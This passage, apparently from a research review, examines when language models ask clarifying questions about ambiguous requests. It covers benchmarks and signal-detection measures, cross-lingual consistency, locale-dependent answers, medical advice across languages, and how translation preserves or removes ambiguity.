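An early method, *CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022), had the model judge whether each question was ambiguous before answering it. The prompt contained a few examples of ambiguous and clear questions, and the probability the model assigned to the word "True" served as its judgment. If the question seemed ambiguous, a further prompt had the model write a clarifying question. A second model, which was given the clear version of the question, then replied as the user, and the first model used that reply to answer.

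Kuhn and colleagues tested this on 200 pairs of trivia questions, such as "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" and "Where in England was she born?" They multiplied the score for an answer by 0.8 if the model had first asked a needless question:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Answer as usual | 34.25 |
| Tell the model to ask if the question is ambiguous | 37.50 |
| Always ask | 48.25 |
| CLAM | 54.40 |

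The simple instruction had little effect because the model, a GPT-3 version from OpenAI, still rarely asked. Most of CLAM's advantage over always asking comes from the penalty for needless questions. Without it, CLAM scores 54.75 and always asking scores 53.5. Whether selective asking is worthwhile therefore depends largely on how bad a needless question is.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, don't set a cost. They give a system a budget instead, allowing it to ask about, say, 10% of requests, and measure how well it spends it. Random choice would capture about 10% of the improvement available from asking about everything. Their method, Intent-Sim, estimates how uncertain the user's intention is:

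1. The model writes a clarifying question.
2. It generates ten possible replies from the user.
3. Another model groups replies that mean the same thing.
4. The system calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ *P* log₂ *P*, where *P* is each group's share of the replies. It asks first about the requests with the highest entropy.

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. For "There, on the trunk", 60% meant part of a car and 40% meant a large box, which gives 0.97 bits. The request about the trunk would take priority for a clarifying question because its entropy is higher.

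The entropy corresponds roughly to the uncertainty about *p* in the cost rule, but it doesn't reflect how harmful a wrong guess would be. With GPT-3 answering AmbigQA questions, asking for clarification on 10% of them captured 17% of the available improvement. With the smaller Llama 2 7B, it captured only 6%, worse than choosing questions at random. The simulated replies come from the model being tested, so a reading it never generates doesn't add to the entropy.

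Zhang and Choi also show that clarifying questions help less when one reading is dominant, because people usually mean that reading and the model often picks it without asking. When they counted every reading equally, a clarifying exchange raised GPT-3's accuracy on AmbigQA from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they used the readings that matched the answers originally collected for the questions, it raised accuracy only from 51.8% to 61.8%.

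In *Generation Space Size*, Yu, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of ambiguity without asking the model to judge whether a prompt was ambiguous. They sampled ten replies to each prompt and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. In all five small open models they tested, replies varied more on average for prompts that needed clarification than for those that didn't. This supports the idea that models carry some information about ambiguity even when they don't mention it, though the two groups of prompts may still overlap a great deal. Replies also varied more for prompts on which a model sometimes asked a clarifying question, but that result may be partly circular, because a mixture of questions and answers is more varied than a set of answers.

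### Longer conversations and searches

In real use, a model often has to decide more than once whether to ask or answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* requires this choice at each turn of a conversation. It contains 1,020 ambiguous requests, each continued in six ways by a simulated user who replies precisely, vaguely, off the point, inconsistently or incorrectly, or who refuses to explain.

Every conversation in this test opens with an ambiguous request, so the correct first response is always to ask a question. GPT-4.1 did so 77.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% in Su and Cardie's test. Part of the gap may come from the requests, which differ between the two tests and here include some as open as "Help me write a report." But offering the model an explicit choice probably also made it more likely to ask.

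After the user's first reply, the models differed greatly in how often they asked again:

| Model | After a precise reply | After a vague reply | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.2% | 94.8% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3% | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 81.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 36.5% | 27.1% |

The models were supposed to ask another question only after a vague reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 74.8% across the six types of user and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.9%, but four of the six types call for another question, so a model that always asked would average 67%. If vague replies count as the ambiguous cases and precise ones as the clear cases, *d′* is about 1.3 for Claude and 1.5 for Qwen, so the models differ mainly in their threshold for asking. Some of the questions Claude asked after precise replies may also have been reasonable, because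 a request for a report lacks several details and a precise reply supplies only one.

The benchmark's main finding is that models answer too early as conversations go on, but the drop in scores between turns is weak evidence for this. GPT-4.1's average score falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second. However, for all ten models, the second-turn score is within one percentage point of the product of the first-turn score and the average across user types. We would expect this if a conversation counted as correct only when the model got both turns right. A score calculated that way would fall even if the model did just as well on the second turn as on the first.

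Search agents can also look for more information instead of asking. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built DiscoBench, a set of 211 research tasks written mostly in Chinese. Each task is a chain of steps, and at each step an agent can search, ask a simulated user or answer. The tasks contain 463 unclear points, about 27% of which are factual errors in the request rather than ambiguities.

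Gemini 3.1 Pro asked an average of 0.81 questions per task, Claude Opus 4.7 asked 0.58 and Qwen3.6-Max only 0.07. When Tao and colleagues warned the agents about possible ambiguity, these averages rose to 1.40, 1.05 and 0.42. Across ten models, the average F1 score for detecting ambiguity rose from 45.3 to 64.9. Most of this improvement probably came from a lower threshold for asking, because a general warning doesn't identify which steps are unclear.

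The extra questions raised average accuracy on the whole task only from 28.6% to 33.7%, and Opus 4.7's accuracy fell slightly. Removing the ambiguity from the tasks raised accuracy by 27 to 40 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *AI search agents don't fail at searching, they fail at asking*, a news report on the benchmark. The gains differ partly because even the warned agents asked about well under two points per task.

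The Decoder also reports that, at unclear steps, agents that searched and then asked succeeded 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed directly and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. Repeated searching may mean that an agent has detected a problem but hasn't told the user. But agents probably search more on harder steps, so the figures don't show that searching lowered their success rate. And the simulated user always gives a useful clue and never loses patience, which makes asking look better than it would with real people.

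*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* analysed 100 conversations in which one person, who could see a target structure, told another how to build it in Minecraft. The builders asked 182 clarifying questions, mostly about task details such as colour or orientation. Only one came near an ambiguous reference, and it came later in the conversation. In the 16 cases where a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the scene, no builder asked directly which was meant. Llama 3.3 70B asked about five of these cases.

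This is not good evidence that people are worse at noticing ambiguity. Builders often placed the blocks and then asked "like that?" In Minecraft a wrong block is easy to remove and the other person is watching, so *L* is small and acting first is usually efficient. But after the instruction "now the same thing on the other side", one builder guessed and later had to redo much of the structure, whereas a model asked how to mirror it. The comparison also favours questions from the models, because the researchers had told them to ask if an instruction was potentially unclear. The numbers are small, and one person decided which questions were relevant.

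People's habits in Minecraft are also a poor guide to when a model booking flights should ask for clarification, because a mistake can be expensive and the user may not be watching.

### Whether training teaches models to answer first

Su and Cardie blame preference training, in which people or other models compare replies and the chat model is trained to produce the preferred kind more often. Someone who doesn't see the rest of the conversation may well prefer an answer over a clarifying question, because the benefit of a question appears only after the user responds. *STaR-GATE* (2024), which trained a model to ask clarifying questions, likewise describes preference training as optimising single replies.

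The explanation is plausible, but Su and Cardie didn't test it. They tested finished models, so their results can't show how training changed them.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) comes closer to a causal test. The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, and repeatedly measured how closely its use of clarifying questions matched people's. Training it to imitate example replies had no detectable effect on this agreement. They then trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, and agreement fell as the number of training steps increased (correlation −0.78).

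Because the researchers varied the training within one model, differences between models can't explain the result. The evidence is still limited. Successive versions of a model in training resemble each other, so they are not independent observations. Agreement can also fall because a model asks in the wrong places, although the study found that preference training made such conversational checks rarer. The result comes from one small model in 2023, and training may not have had the same effect on GPT-4.1.

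Other experiments, however, show that models learn to ask when training rewards it. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) describes a method that simulates the rest of the conversation, scores each question by the accuracy of the final answer, and then uses DPO to teach the model to ask only when necessary. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewards clarification directly. DPO reduced appropriate clarification in one setting and was used to teach it in another, which suggests that the preferences used in training matter more than the algorithm.

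Training a model to ask clarifying questions need not make it slower or more expensive to run. In a study with human users, *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) found that an assistant trained this way produced results closer to the intended reference than the original model did. The trained assistant also used about half as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per round, mostly because it did less internal reasoning.

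Preference training can't be the whole explanation, however. Kuhn and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the original GPT-3, which had been trained only to continue text. They suggested that training data contains few conversations with clarifying questions, but did not test this. Measuring how much preference training contributes in current models would require giving the same requests to versions saved before and after it. For commercial models, usually only the developers can make this comparison.

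## What consistency across languages means

A developer who says that a model handles ambiguous requests consistently in English and Spanish could mean four things. The model may ask clarifying questions at the same rate in both languages. It may make the same decision about whether to ask for both requests in each matched pair. It may distinguish ambiguous requests from clear ones equally well in both languages. Or it may be equally useful to speakers of both languages.

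### Four meanings

Equal asking rates are the easiest to measure, but they can hide a lot. Suppose a model receives four requests that are ambiguous in both languages:

| Request | In English | In Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "Book me a flight to Paris on Friday" | Asks | Goes ahead |
| "Send the patient's record to Varun" | Asks | Goes ahead |
| "Delete the old files" | Goes ahead | Asks |
| "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" | Goes ahead | Asks |
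| **Asking rate** | **50%** | **50%** |

The model asks clarifying questions at the same rate in English and Spanish, but its decisions differ on every request. When it doesn't ask, an English speaker may lose files they wanted to keep, and a Spanish speaker may get a ticket from the wrong city.

Requiring the same decision on each item would expose this problem. However, a model that hardly ever asks will make the same decision in both languages on almost every item. GPT-4.1 asked about 0.3% of the ambiguous questions in Su and Cardie's English test. If it asked equally rarely in Spanish, its decisions would match on at least 99.4% of the items, even if it never asked about the same item in both languages. A more informative figure is the share of items the model asked about in both languages, out of those it asked about in at least one. Replies also vary from run to run, so testers should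 compare the agreement between English and Spanish with the agreement between two runs in English.

A model can distinguish ambiguous from clear requests equally well in two languages but ask less readily in one of them. For example, if it asks a clarifying question for 69% of ambiguous requests (hits) and 31% of clear ones (false alarms) in English, and for 50% and 16% in Spanish, its sensitivity (*d′*) is about 1 in both languages.

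Equal usefulness matters most to users and is the hardest to measure. A clarifying question helps only if the user understands it, it covers the meaning they intended, and the model can then answer well. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after clarification as the bottleneck in multi-turn question answering. A model could therefore ask equally good questions in two languages and still help speakers of one language less.

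If a model makes the same decision about whether to ask a clarifying question on every item in two languages, its asking rates are equal. Its sensitivity is also equal, provided that the labels are right in both languages. The model isn't necessarily useful, though, because a model that never asks is also perfectly consistent.

### From fewer questions to worse detection

Suppose a model asks about fewer of the ambiguous requests in language X than in English. It is tempting to conclude that the model detects ambiguity worse in X, but this needs four premises:

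1. The items are as ambiguous in X as in English.
2. Their wording is as sound in X.
3. The scoring is as accurate in X.
4. The model's threshold for asking is the same in X.

If all four hold and the gap is too large to be chance, the conclusion follows. The formulas for sensitivity (*d′*) and threshold (*c*) combine to give *z*(hits) = *d′*/2 − *c*, so if *c* stays the same, a lower hit rate means a lower *d′*.

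A failure of the first premise can produce a gap by itself, as in the earlier German example, or hide a real difference. Suppose the model asks a clarifying question for 40% of the items in both languages, but half of the items are no longer ambiguous in X. If it asks for 4% of the clear items, it must ask for 76% of those that are still ambiguous, since 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 4% = 40%. The overall rates would match even though the model asks much more often in X when a question is needed.

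Faulty wording can raise the rate, because a model may ask what a garbled request means, or lower it, because the garbling may hide the second reading. The original wording can also be faulty. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of translated school maths problems, changed 22 of the English questions (8.8%) to remove ambiguities or make them clearer. One asked for a duration without saying the answer should be in minutes. A translator who added "in minutes" would have made that question clearer in X than in English.

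If the scoring is less accurate in X, the model may ask just as often but the scorer misses some of its questions. If the threshold differs, the model may detect ambiguity equally well in X but be less ready to ask about it. The second explanation is a serious possibility, given the gap Su and Cardie found between judging a question ambiguous and asking about it.

Adding clear requests and calculating *d′* deals with the fourth premise. It does nothing for the other three.

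### When behaviour should differ

The first premise can fail even with a perfect translation. The language of "When is the next election?", for example, is a clue to the user's country, and the cost rule shows how a model should use it. Suppose the most likely country has a probability of 98% when the question is in Japanese (Japan), 85% in German (Germany) and 25% in Spanish (Mexico). If an answer about the wrong country is ten times as bad for the user as a clarifying question, the model should ask whenever that probability is below 90%. Under this rule, it would ask in German and Spanish but answer directly in Japanese. To ask equally often in all three languages, it would have to ask Japanese speakers a needless question or guess which country Spanish speakers mean.

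Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested 32 models on questions of this kind, such as "Who was the first president?" and "When does the tax year end?" They wrote 44 questions in 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 regions. They point out that the language of a question often doesn't identify the country, since French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries.

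In languages other than English, the models' replies contained the American answer 50% of the time, although only 26% of the correct local answers matched it. The models replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5% of replies, and unnecessarily added the American answer to the correct local one in 17.5%. Where several countries share a language, the models favoured those with larger populations. That is a reasonable way to guess, but it means that people in Honduras or Mali get the wrong country's answer more often than people in Mexico or France.

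These figures show what models assume, not how often they ask clarifying questions. The measure of American bias also counts any reply that includes the American answer, even as one item in a list. A Spanish reply giving the rule for several countries, including the United States, would alert the user to the ambiguity but add to the apparent bias.

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about laws and public services, in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When they told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of replies to English prompts assumed American rules and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. This instruction discourages clarifying questions, and without it the English replies often covered several countries or stayed general. Wang and Suresh warn that language may not be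 the only cause, because the translated prompts differ in wording and the chatbot companies may add hidden instructions.

They recommend that models ask for the user's location or state which country an answer applies to. For legal questions, this seems right even when the language strongly suggests one country, because immigrants and international students often write in the language they find most comfortable. A Chinese speaker who asks about unemployment insurance may live in Germany. Wrong advice could cost them their benefits, so a 90% chance of having the right country isn't enough.

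### Separating questions that vary by place

Many questions have the same answer everywhere, and a model should treat those alike in every language. In *XLQA*, Roh, Ju and Lee (2025) tried to separate them from questions whose answers depend on the locale. They used GPT-4.1 to translate 3,000 English questions from existing datasets into seven other languages, then back again so that faulty translations could be discarded. GPT-4.1 also searched the web for an answer suited to each language. Human annotators checked any answer that conflicted with the English one.

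The correct answer to "How long did it take the Twin Towers to be built?" can depend on the language of the question. The English answer is about the World Trade Center, while the Korean answer is about the LG Twin Towers in Seoul. A benchmark that copied the English answer into Korean would mark the Korean answer wrong.

Roh and colleagues classified 2,356 questions as varying by locale. (They give this as 73.9%, but it is 78.5% of 3,000.) Models did much worse on these questions. The table shows F1, which here measures how many words a model's answer shares with the reference answer:

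| Model | Same everywhere, all languages | Varies, all languages | Same everywhere, English | Varies, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 57.0 | 29.1 | 72.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.3 | 25.4 | 75.4 | 40.3 |
| Exaone 7.8B | 30.5 | 14.5 | 65.3 | 30.6 |

The drop is about as large in English as on average across the eight languages, and for two of the models it is larger in English. The questions in the second group may simply be harder, although Roh and colleagues take the drop as a sign that models lack local knowledge.

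Some of them also don't seem to depend on locale. For example, "who played TJ on Head of the Class?" and "who won America's Got Talent in 2015?" have one correct answer wherever someone asks. If GPT-4.1 gave a different answer in Arabic, it probably made a mistake that the annotators missed. In *MUBENCH*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to look for items whose correct answer might shift with culture. It flagged about 1.1% of 4.3 million translated test items, a very different figure. They used other kinds of questions and a narrower criterion, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many ordinary requests vary by locale.

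The distinction is still useful, but it doesn't determine when a model should ask for clarification. XLQA assigns one answer to each language, as if the language determined what the user meant. A Korean speaker could easily mean the World Trade Center, so the Korean question may need clarification even if the English one doesn't. *MAPLE* (2026) avoids this problem by supplying the country separately. It uses questions such as "Which grades are primary school?" and pairs each locale with one that has a different answer, to test whether the model changes its answer when the country changes.

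### Whether people ask differently

A difference in asking rates might also be right if speakers of some languages expect fewer questions. The best evidence about people comes from informal conversation. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied 48.5 hours of it in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Italian, Siwu (a language of Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases, about one every 1.4 minutes, of "other-initiated repair", in which a listener signals a problem with what someone has just said and the speaker fixes it.

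Listeners in all 12 languages relied on the same three devices:

| Device | Example | What it tells the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | Something went wrong |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | Which part was the problem |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | What the listener thinks it meant |

On average, these made up 92% of the cases in a language. People preferred the most specific device they could manage. They used an open request 78% of the time when noise had interfered, compared with 39% otherwise. If a first attempt failed, they tended to become more specific. The question and the fix together were usually about as long as the original remark.

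These results make it hard to excuse a model that rarely asks clarifying questions in Italian by claiming that Italians don't ask them. They also suggest that "Do you mean the animal?" is a better question than "What do you mean?" in any of these languages, because it takes less work to answer.

The repair rates that Dingemanse and colleagues measured don't show how often a written assistant should ask a clarifying question. The rates are repairs per minute, not the share of ambiguous remarks that drew a question, and many of the repairs dealt with trouble hearing. The speakers were also family and friends, who may question each other more freely than strangers do. Even among family and friends, languages may differ in how often people choose an open request over a specific one. *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, a study of Vietnamese, notes that the forms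 also differ in how they handle responsibility for the problem. A question that sounds neutral in English might therefore sound like a complaint if translated word for word.

*Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that people in written online discussions often start a repair that nobody completes. If users of an assistant also leave its questions unanswered, asking is less useful than the simple cost rule implies. Whether this varies by language is unknown, and the most direct way to find out would be to study people using an assistant in each language.

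### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers often measure how well a model's answers agree across languages. This agreement depends heavily on accuracy. A model that answers every factual question correctly in English and Japanese also gives the same answers in both, so improving a model's accuracy tends to improve its consistency too.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues devised a test to separate the two in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026), a study of ways to help models recall facts. In one method, the model works through a question in each of a fixed set of languages, and the most common answer becomes the final one. They compared this with answering in the language of the question, using facts about 2,000 entities in 13 languages.

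For each question and each pair of languages, they recorded whether both answers were correct, one was correct or both were wrong. They worked out how often the ordinary method gave consistent answers in each of these three states, and then applied those rates to the new method's mix of states:

Expected consistency = Σ *P*<sub>old</sub>(consistent | *s*) × *P*<sub>new</sub>(*s*)

Here *s* stands for each of the three states in turn. The result is how consistent the new method would be if it had changed only the accuracy of the answers.

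| | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Ordinary method, observed | 49.8% |
| New method, expected from accuracy alone | 68.1% |
| New method, observed | 74.1% |

Accuracy accounts for about three quarters of the improvement, which leaves 6 points unexplained. Two tests that hold the accuracy state constant also found a difference (*p* < 0.001). These *p*-values may be too small if the tests treated every pair as independent, because the same answer appears in many pairs.

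The extra consistency doesn't necessarily help users. Two correct answers to the same question nearly always agree, so much of the gain probably comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong. The method makes this likely because it uses the same set of languages whichever language the question is asked in, and so can produce the same wrong answer each time.

This test can't be applied directly to the decision to ask. If a request is ambiguous in both languages, asking is right and not asking is wrong, so the decisions in the two languages agree only when both are right or both are wrong. The accuracy state therefore fully determines whether they agree, which leaves no consistency to explain separately.

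A tester can instead compare the observed agreement with the agreement expected if mistakes in the two languages were independent. If a model makes the right decision 80% of the time in each language, independent mistakes would give 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% agreement. Agreement of 90% would mean that the model tends to fail on the same requests in both languages, perhaps because some requests are harder in any language. The original test would still work for comparing the content of the questions, such as whether the model offers the same readings in English and Japanese.

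### The dispute over medical answers

Researchers disagree about whether answers to medical questions should match across languages. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments and reports a survey of 348 professionals.

The case for consistency is that the human body and the evidence about drugs don't change with the language of a question. A patient who asks in Hindi shouldn't get worse advice than one who asks in English. One study in the review found that GPT-4o and Qwen3 rated depression as less severe when prompted in Chinese, which is hard to see as helpful adaptation. Most multilingual medical benchmarks favor consistency by default, because they pair translated questions with the original answers.

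The case for adaptation is that good medical advice also depends on where the patient lives. American guidelines on who needs osteoporosis treatment combine bone density with a risk calculator that uses about 10 variables, while German-speaking countries use a tool with more than 50. Another study in the review examined a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. The chatbot lost points on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States and its breastfeeding advice left out American federal law.

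The survey's respondents disagreed on whether to favour consistency or adaptation. At least 75% of the anthropologists in each country favoured adaptation. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany and 53% in Spain favoured consistency, while 57% in the United States favoured adaptation. Researchers in language technology were also divided. All the respondents came from three Western countries, and Bui and colleagues found no study that had tested which approach helps patients more.

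The survey's forced choice also left out a sensible position, that a doctor should follow the guidelines of the patient's *country*, whatever language the patient uses. The adaptation option said that answers should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the *language*. Bui and colleagues themselves point out that a question in Spanish could come from a physician in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. *HerHealthEval* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, avoids the problem by limiting its claims to language and register and not treating language as a stand-in for culture.

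Much of the disagreement goes away if the model finds out where the patient is. A model should give the same explanation of how a drug works in every language. But when to start bowel cancer screening depends on national guidelines. If the conversation doesn't make the user's country clear, the model should ask, or say which country's guidelines it is using, in English as well as in Spanish. Bui and colleagues found no benchmark that separates these two kinds of medical question, so anyone scoring consistency would have to sort the questions first.

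## What happens to an ambiguity in translation

When someone translates an ambiguous request, the ambiguity can survive, disappear or turn into a different one. Translation can also make a clear request ambiguous.

| Outcome | English request | Translation | Readings after translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives | "My mouse isn't moving. What should I do?" | German: *Meine Maus bewegt sich nicht. Was soll ich tun?* | A pet or a computer mouse, as in English |
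| Disappears | The same request | Brazilian Portuguese: *Meu mouse não está se mexendo. O que eu faço?* | Only a computer mouse |
| Changes | "Find me a yellow bag and chair." | Persian: *kif va sandali-ye zard*, literally "bag and chair yellow" | Both are yellow, or only the chair is (in English, both or only the bag) |
| Appears | "My son called his grandmother because he had a fever. What should he take?" | Spanish: *Mi hijo llamó a su abuela porque tenía fiebre. ¿Qué debería tomar?* | The son, the grandmother or the user has the fever (in English, only the son) |

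A word stays ambiguous in translation when the other language also uses a single word for the same senses. German speakers also call the computer device a mouse, so the first request is equally unclear in German. Brazilians use the English word for the device and other words for the animal, which removes the ambiguity. In Portugal, people call both a *rato*, so the request stays ambiguous. Whether a "Portuguese" test keeps this item could therefore depend on where the translator comes from.

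Grammatical gender can settle what a pronoun refers to. In "The lamp fell on the table and it broke. How do I fix it?", "it" could be the lamp or the table. In German, *Lampe* is feminine and *Tisch* (table) is masculine, so *sie* refers to the lamp and *er* to the table, and the translator has to pick one. In Spanish, *lámpara* and *mesa* are both feminine, so *¿Cómo la arreglo?* ("How do I fix it?") could still refer to either.

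English has one word for "you", whereas German has *du* for a friend, *ihr* for several friends and *Sie* for anyone the speaker addresses formally. In most requests "you" refers to the model, and the choice affects only the tone. But it matters in "How do I say 'Are you free on Friday?' in German?", because the best answer depends on whether the message is for a friend, a group or a boss. Someone translating this request into Spanish has to choose a verb form for the quoted question. If they choose *¿Estás libre el viernes?*, the message is for one person the user knows well, and the request is no longer ambiguous.

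Spanish speakers usually leave out subject pronouns because the verb ending often identifies the person. But *tenía* ("had") and *debería* ("should") have the same form for "I", "he" and "she", so the request about the fever becomes ambiguous. The right medicine and dose could differ for a child and his grandmother. The translator could keep the request clear by writing *él tenía fiebre* ("he had a fever"), though this sounds slightly emphatic. Japanese speakers also leave out subjects, and Japanese verbs don't mark the person at all.

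### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

A translator can keep an ambiguity if the target language has a correct translation with both readings; otherwise the loss is unavoidable. German has no such translation of the bat request, so its ambiguity has to be lost.

The lamp example is less simple. A translator into German who keeps the pronoun has to choose which object it refers to, but one who rewords the request can leave the object open by writing *…dabei ist etwas kaputtgegangen. Wie repariere ich das?* ("…something broke. How do I fix that?"). Whether the loss of ambiguity was avoidable therefore depends on how much rewording the translator may do.

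Mehrparvar and Pezzelle tried to separate the two causes as part of a project on detecting ambiguous sentences. Their method had three steps:

1. M2M100, a translation model that Facebook released in 2020, translated ambiguous and clear English sentences into 14 languages and then back into English.
2. For both directions, they recorded the model's hidden representation, the list of numbers with which it internally encodes a sentence. They trained small neural networks to predict the second list from the first.
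3. A classifier used the prediction errors to label each sentence as ambiguous or clear.

The best classifier using all 14 languages was right 94.9% of the time. A simpler one that used only Persian was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle conclude that the model encodes ambiguity internally. But the classifier may have relied partly on wording, since the clear sentences sometimes contain extra words, such as "both". Even if the model does encode ambiguity, its translations may not preserve it.

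To examine the translations themselves, the two researchers, who between them know Italian and Persian, read those of the sentences that had been misclassified. The paper gives percentages, and the counts here are the smallest that fit all of them:

| | Italian | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sentences that became clear | 44.68% (21 of 47) | 51.02% (25 of 49) |
| Of these, losses due to the translation model | 85.71% (18 of 21) | 0% (0 of 25) |
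| Clear sentences that became ambiguous | 7.69% (2 of 26) | 26.67% (8 of 30) |

On these figures, a careful translator could have kept the ambiguity in 44 of the 47 Italian sentences but in only 24 of the 49 Persian ones. One sentence about a "yellow bag and chair" came back from Persian as "the yellow bag and the chair", with only the bag yellow. A translator who put the adjective at the end would have produced the different ambiguity shown in the first table. Mehrparvar and Pezzelle attribute all the newly ambiguous sentences to differences between the languages.

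These percentages do not estimate how many ambiguities a benchmark would lose. The researchers checked only sentences that the classifier got wrong, which may behave differently from the rest. Many of the sentences are artificial statements about people moving bags and telescopes, not requests to a model. The translation model is also old, and its size is uncertain because the paper gives 15.4 billion parameters but links to a version with 418 million.

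The contrast between 18 of 21 and 0 of 25 may also reflect differences between the judges as much as differences between the languages. If each researcher judged one language, the Italian judge may have allowed more rewording. The researchers call the check preliminary and recommend a much larger one with more participants.

The results are more reassuring for ordinary sentences. *Linear Cross-Lingual Mapping of Sentence Embeddings* (Vasilyev, Isono and Bohannon, 2023) compared the first ten English sentences in each of two public collections with their translations into French, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Ukrainian, and found that the meaning had changed in nine of the 100 pairs. For example, "Muiriel is 20 now" became a Japanese sentence meaning she had just turned 20, and a Ukrainian translator replaced "opposite" with the vaguer "near".

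Vasilyev and colleagues argue that a good translation can usually preserve a sentence's ambiguity, but most of the sentences they examined had little ambiguity. Benchmark builders choose requests because they are ambiguous, so they should expect translation to remove ambiguity more often than someone translating the news would.

### Recent translation models

Newer models translate much better than M2M100 but still make mistakes of this kind. The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 human-written examples in 109 languages, reviewed by other contributors. A contributor could submit an example only if nearly all of up to ten translation systems failed it. Each example comes with rules for what a correct translation must do.

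In one example, models had to translate the Latin prophecy *Ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris* into German. *Nunquam* ("never") can go with the words before it or after it, so the prophecy can mean either "You will go, you will return, never will you die in war" or "You will go, you will return never, you will die in war." Under the rule, the German must leave open whether the person returns or dies. Most models wrote *Du wirst gehen, du wirst zurückkehren, niemals wirst du im Krieg sterben*, which means only that the person will return safely.

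The human translation, *Du wirst gehen zurückkehren niemals sterben im Krieg*, keeps both readings, so the loss was avoidable. It isn't normal German, though. The odd phrasing may suit an oracle, but a user's request phrased that way would look garbled, and a model might ask about the phrasing instead of the ambiguity. For a benchmark of everyday requests, dropping such an item could be better than keeping it in unnatural German.

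Other examples have only one reasonable reading, but the models chose a different one. "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" is about men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used a Czech word for female nurses. In an announcement about a research workshop, most models translated "paper" into German as *Papier*, the material, instead of *Artikel*. If a benchmark contained such translations, items that were clear in the original might become confusing or absurd.

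Translation can also make a question about language pointless. Most models translated the Italian *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* as "How do you say cheese in English?", which contains its own answer. Something similar could happen to Su and Cardie's question "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" If a translator translates the whole question into Spanish, "flower of the dead" is already in Spanish, so the user can only be asking for the flower's name.

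The benchmark can't show how often models lose an ambiguity in normal use. Zouhar and colleagues call it a stress test, and only a small part of it concerns preserving ambiguity. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed roughly 40% of a subset of 911 examples that people had chosen for their difficulty.

Its finding that a general quality check can miss these failures is still useful to anyone translating a test. GPT-5.6 Sol passed between 28% and 36% of the examples, depending on which model applied the rules, but models that judged overall quality without the rules gave its translations average scores between 76 and 90 out of 100.

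Second, models did much better when the prompt included human-written rules about what to look out for. The average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8% with these rules, but only to 12.9% with rules that the models wrote for themselves. Some of the human rules revealed the answer, as the one about *Artikel* did, so an instruction such as "keep both readings of this sentence" would probably help less. But it takes almost no effort to tell a translator, human or machine, which ambiguity an item depends on.

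### Whether translators make texts more explicit

Human translators may also remove ambiguities by writing clearly. Suppose a user writes "My dog ate grass. He was sick. Should I call the vet?" The dog may have been sick before or after eating the grass. A translator who joins the sentences with "because" or "and then" makes the request easier to read but specifies an order of events that the user did not.

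Blum-Kulka (1986), in *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation*, proposed the explicitation hypothesis, which holds that translated texts make the links between their parts more explicit than the originals do, even after allowing for differences between the two languages. She considered this inherent in translation, because translators interpret a text before they rewrite it, and their interpretation shows in the result. She expected the tendency to be strongest in people with little translation experience.

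Séguinot (1988), in *Pragmatics and the Explicitation Hypothesis*, accepted the central idea but not most of the evidence for it. For example, French translations of English texts contain more words, but French style alone may explain that. She proposed a stricter test, under which an addition counts as explicitation only if a correct but less explicit version was possible. The same test separates avoidable from unavoidable losses of ambiguity.

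Séguinot examined about 20,000 words of English insurance and company documents and their French translations. The translators had added linking words and made the connections between sentences clearer, as she had also found in earlier studies of translation from French into English. Since this happens in both directions, it can't be simply because one language is more explicit than the other. However, the French translations used less precise vocabulary than their English originals, while translations into English had used more precise vocabulary. A translator can therefore clarify how two sentences are connected and still make an individual word vaguer.

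Becher (2011), in *Explicitation and implicitation in translation*, rejects the idea that explicitation is inherent in translation. He compared English and German business texts with their translations into the other language, looking for places where translators had made something more or less explicit. He predicted that grammar, vocabulary or the communicative situation would explain every case, and concludes that his findings essentially confirm this.

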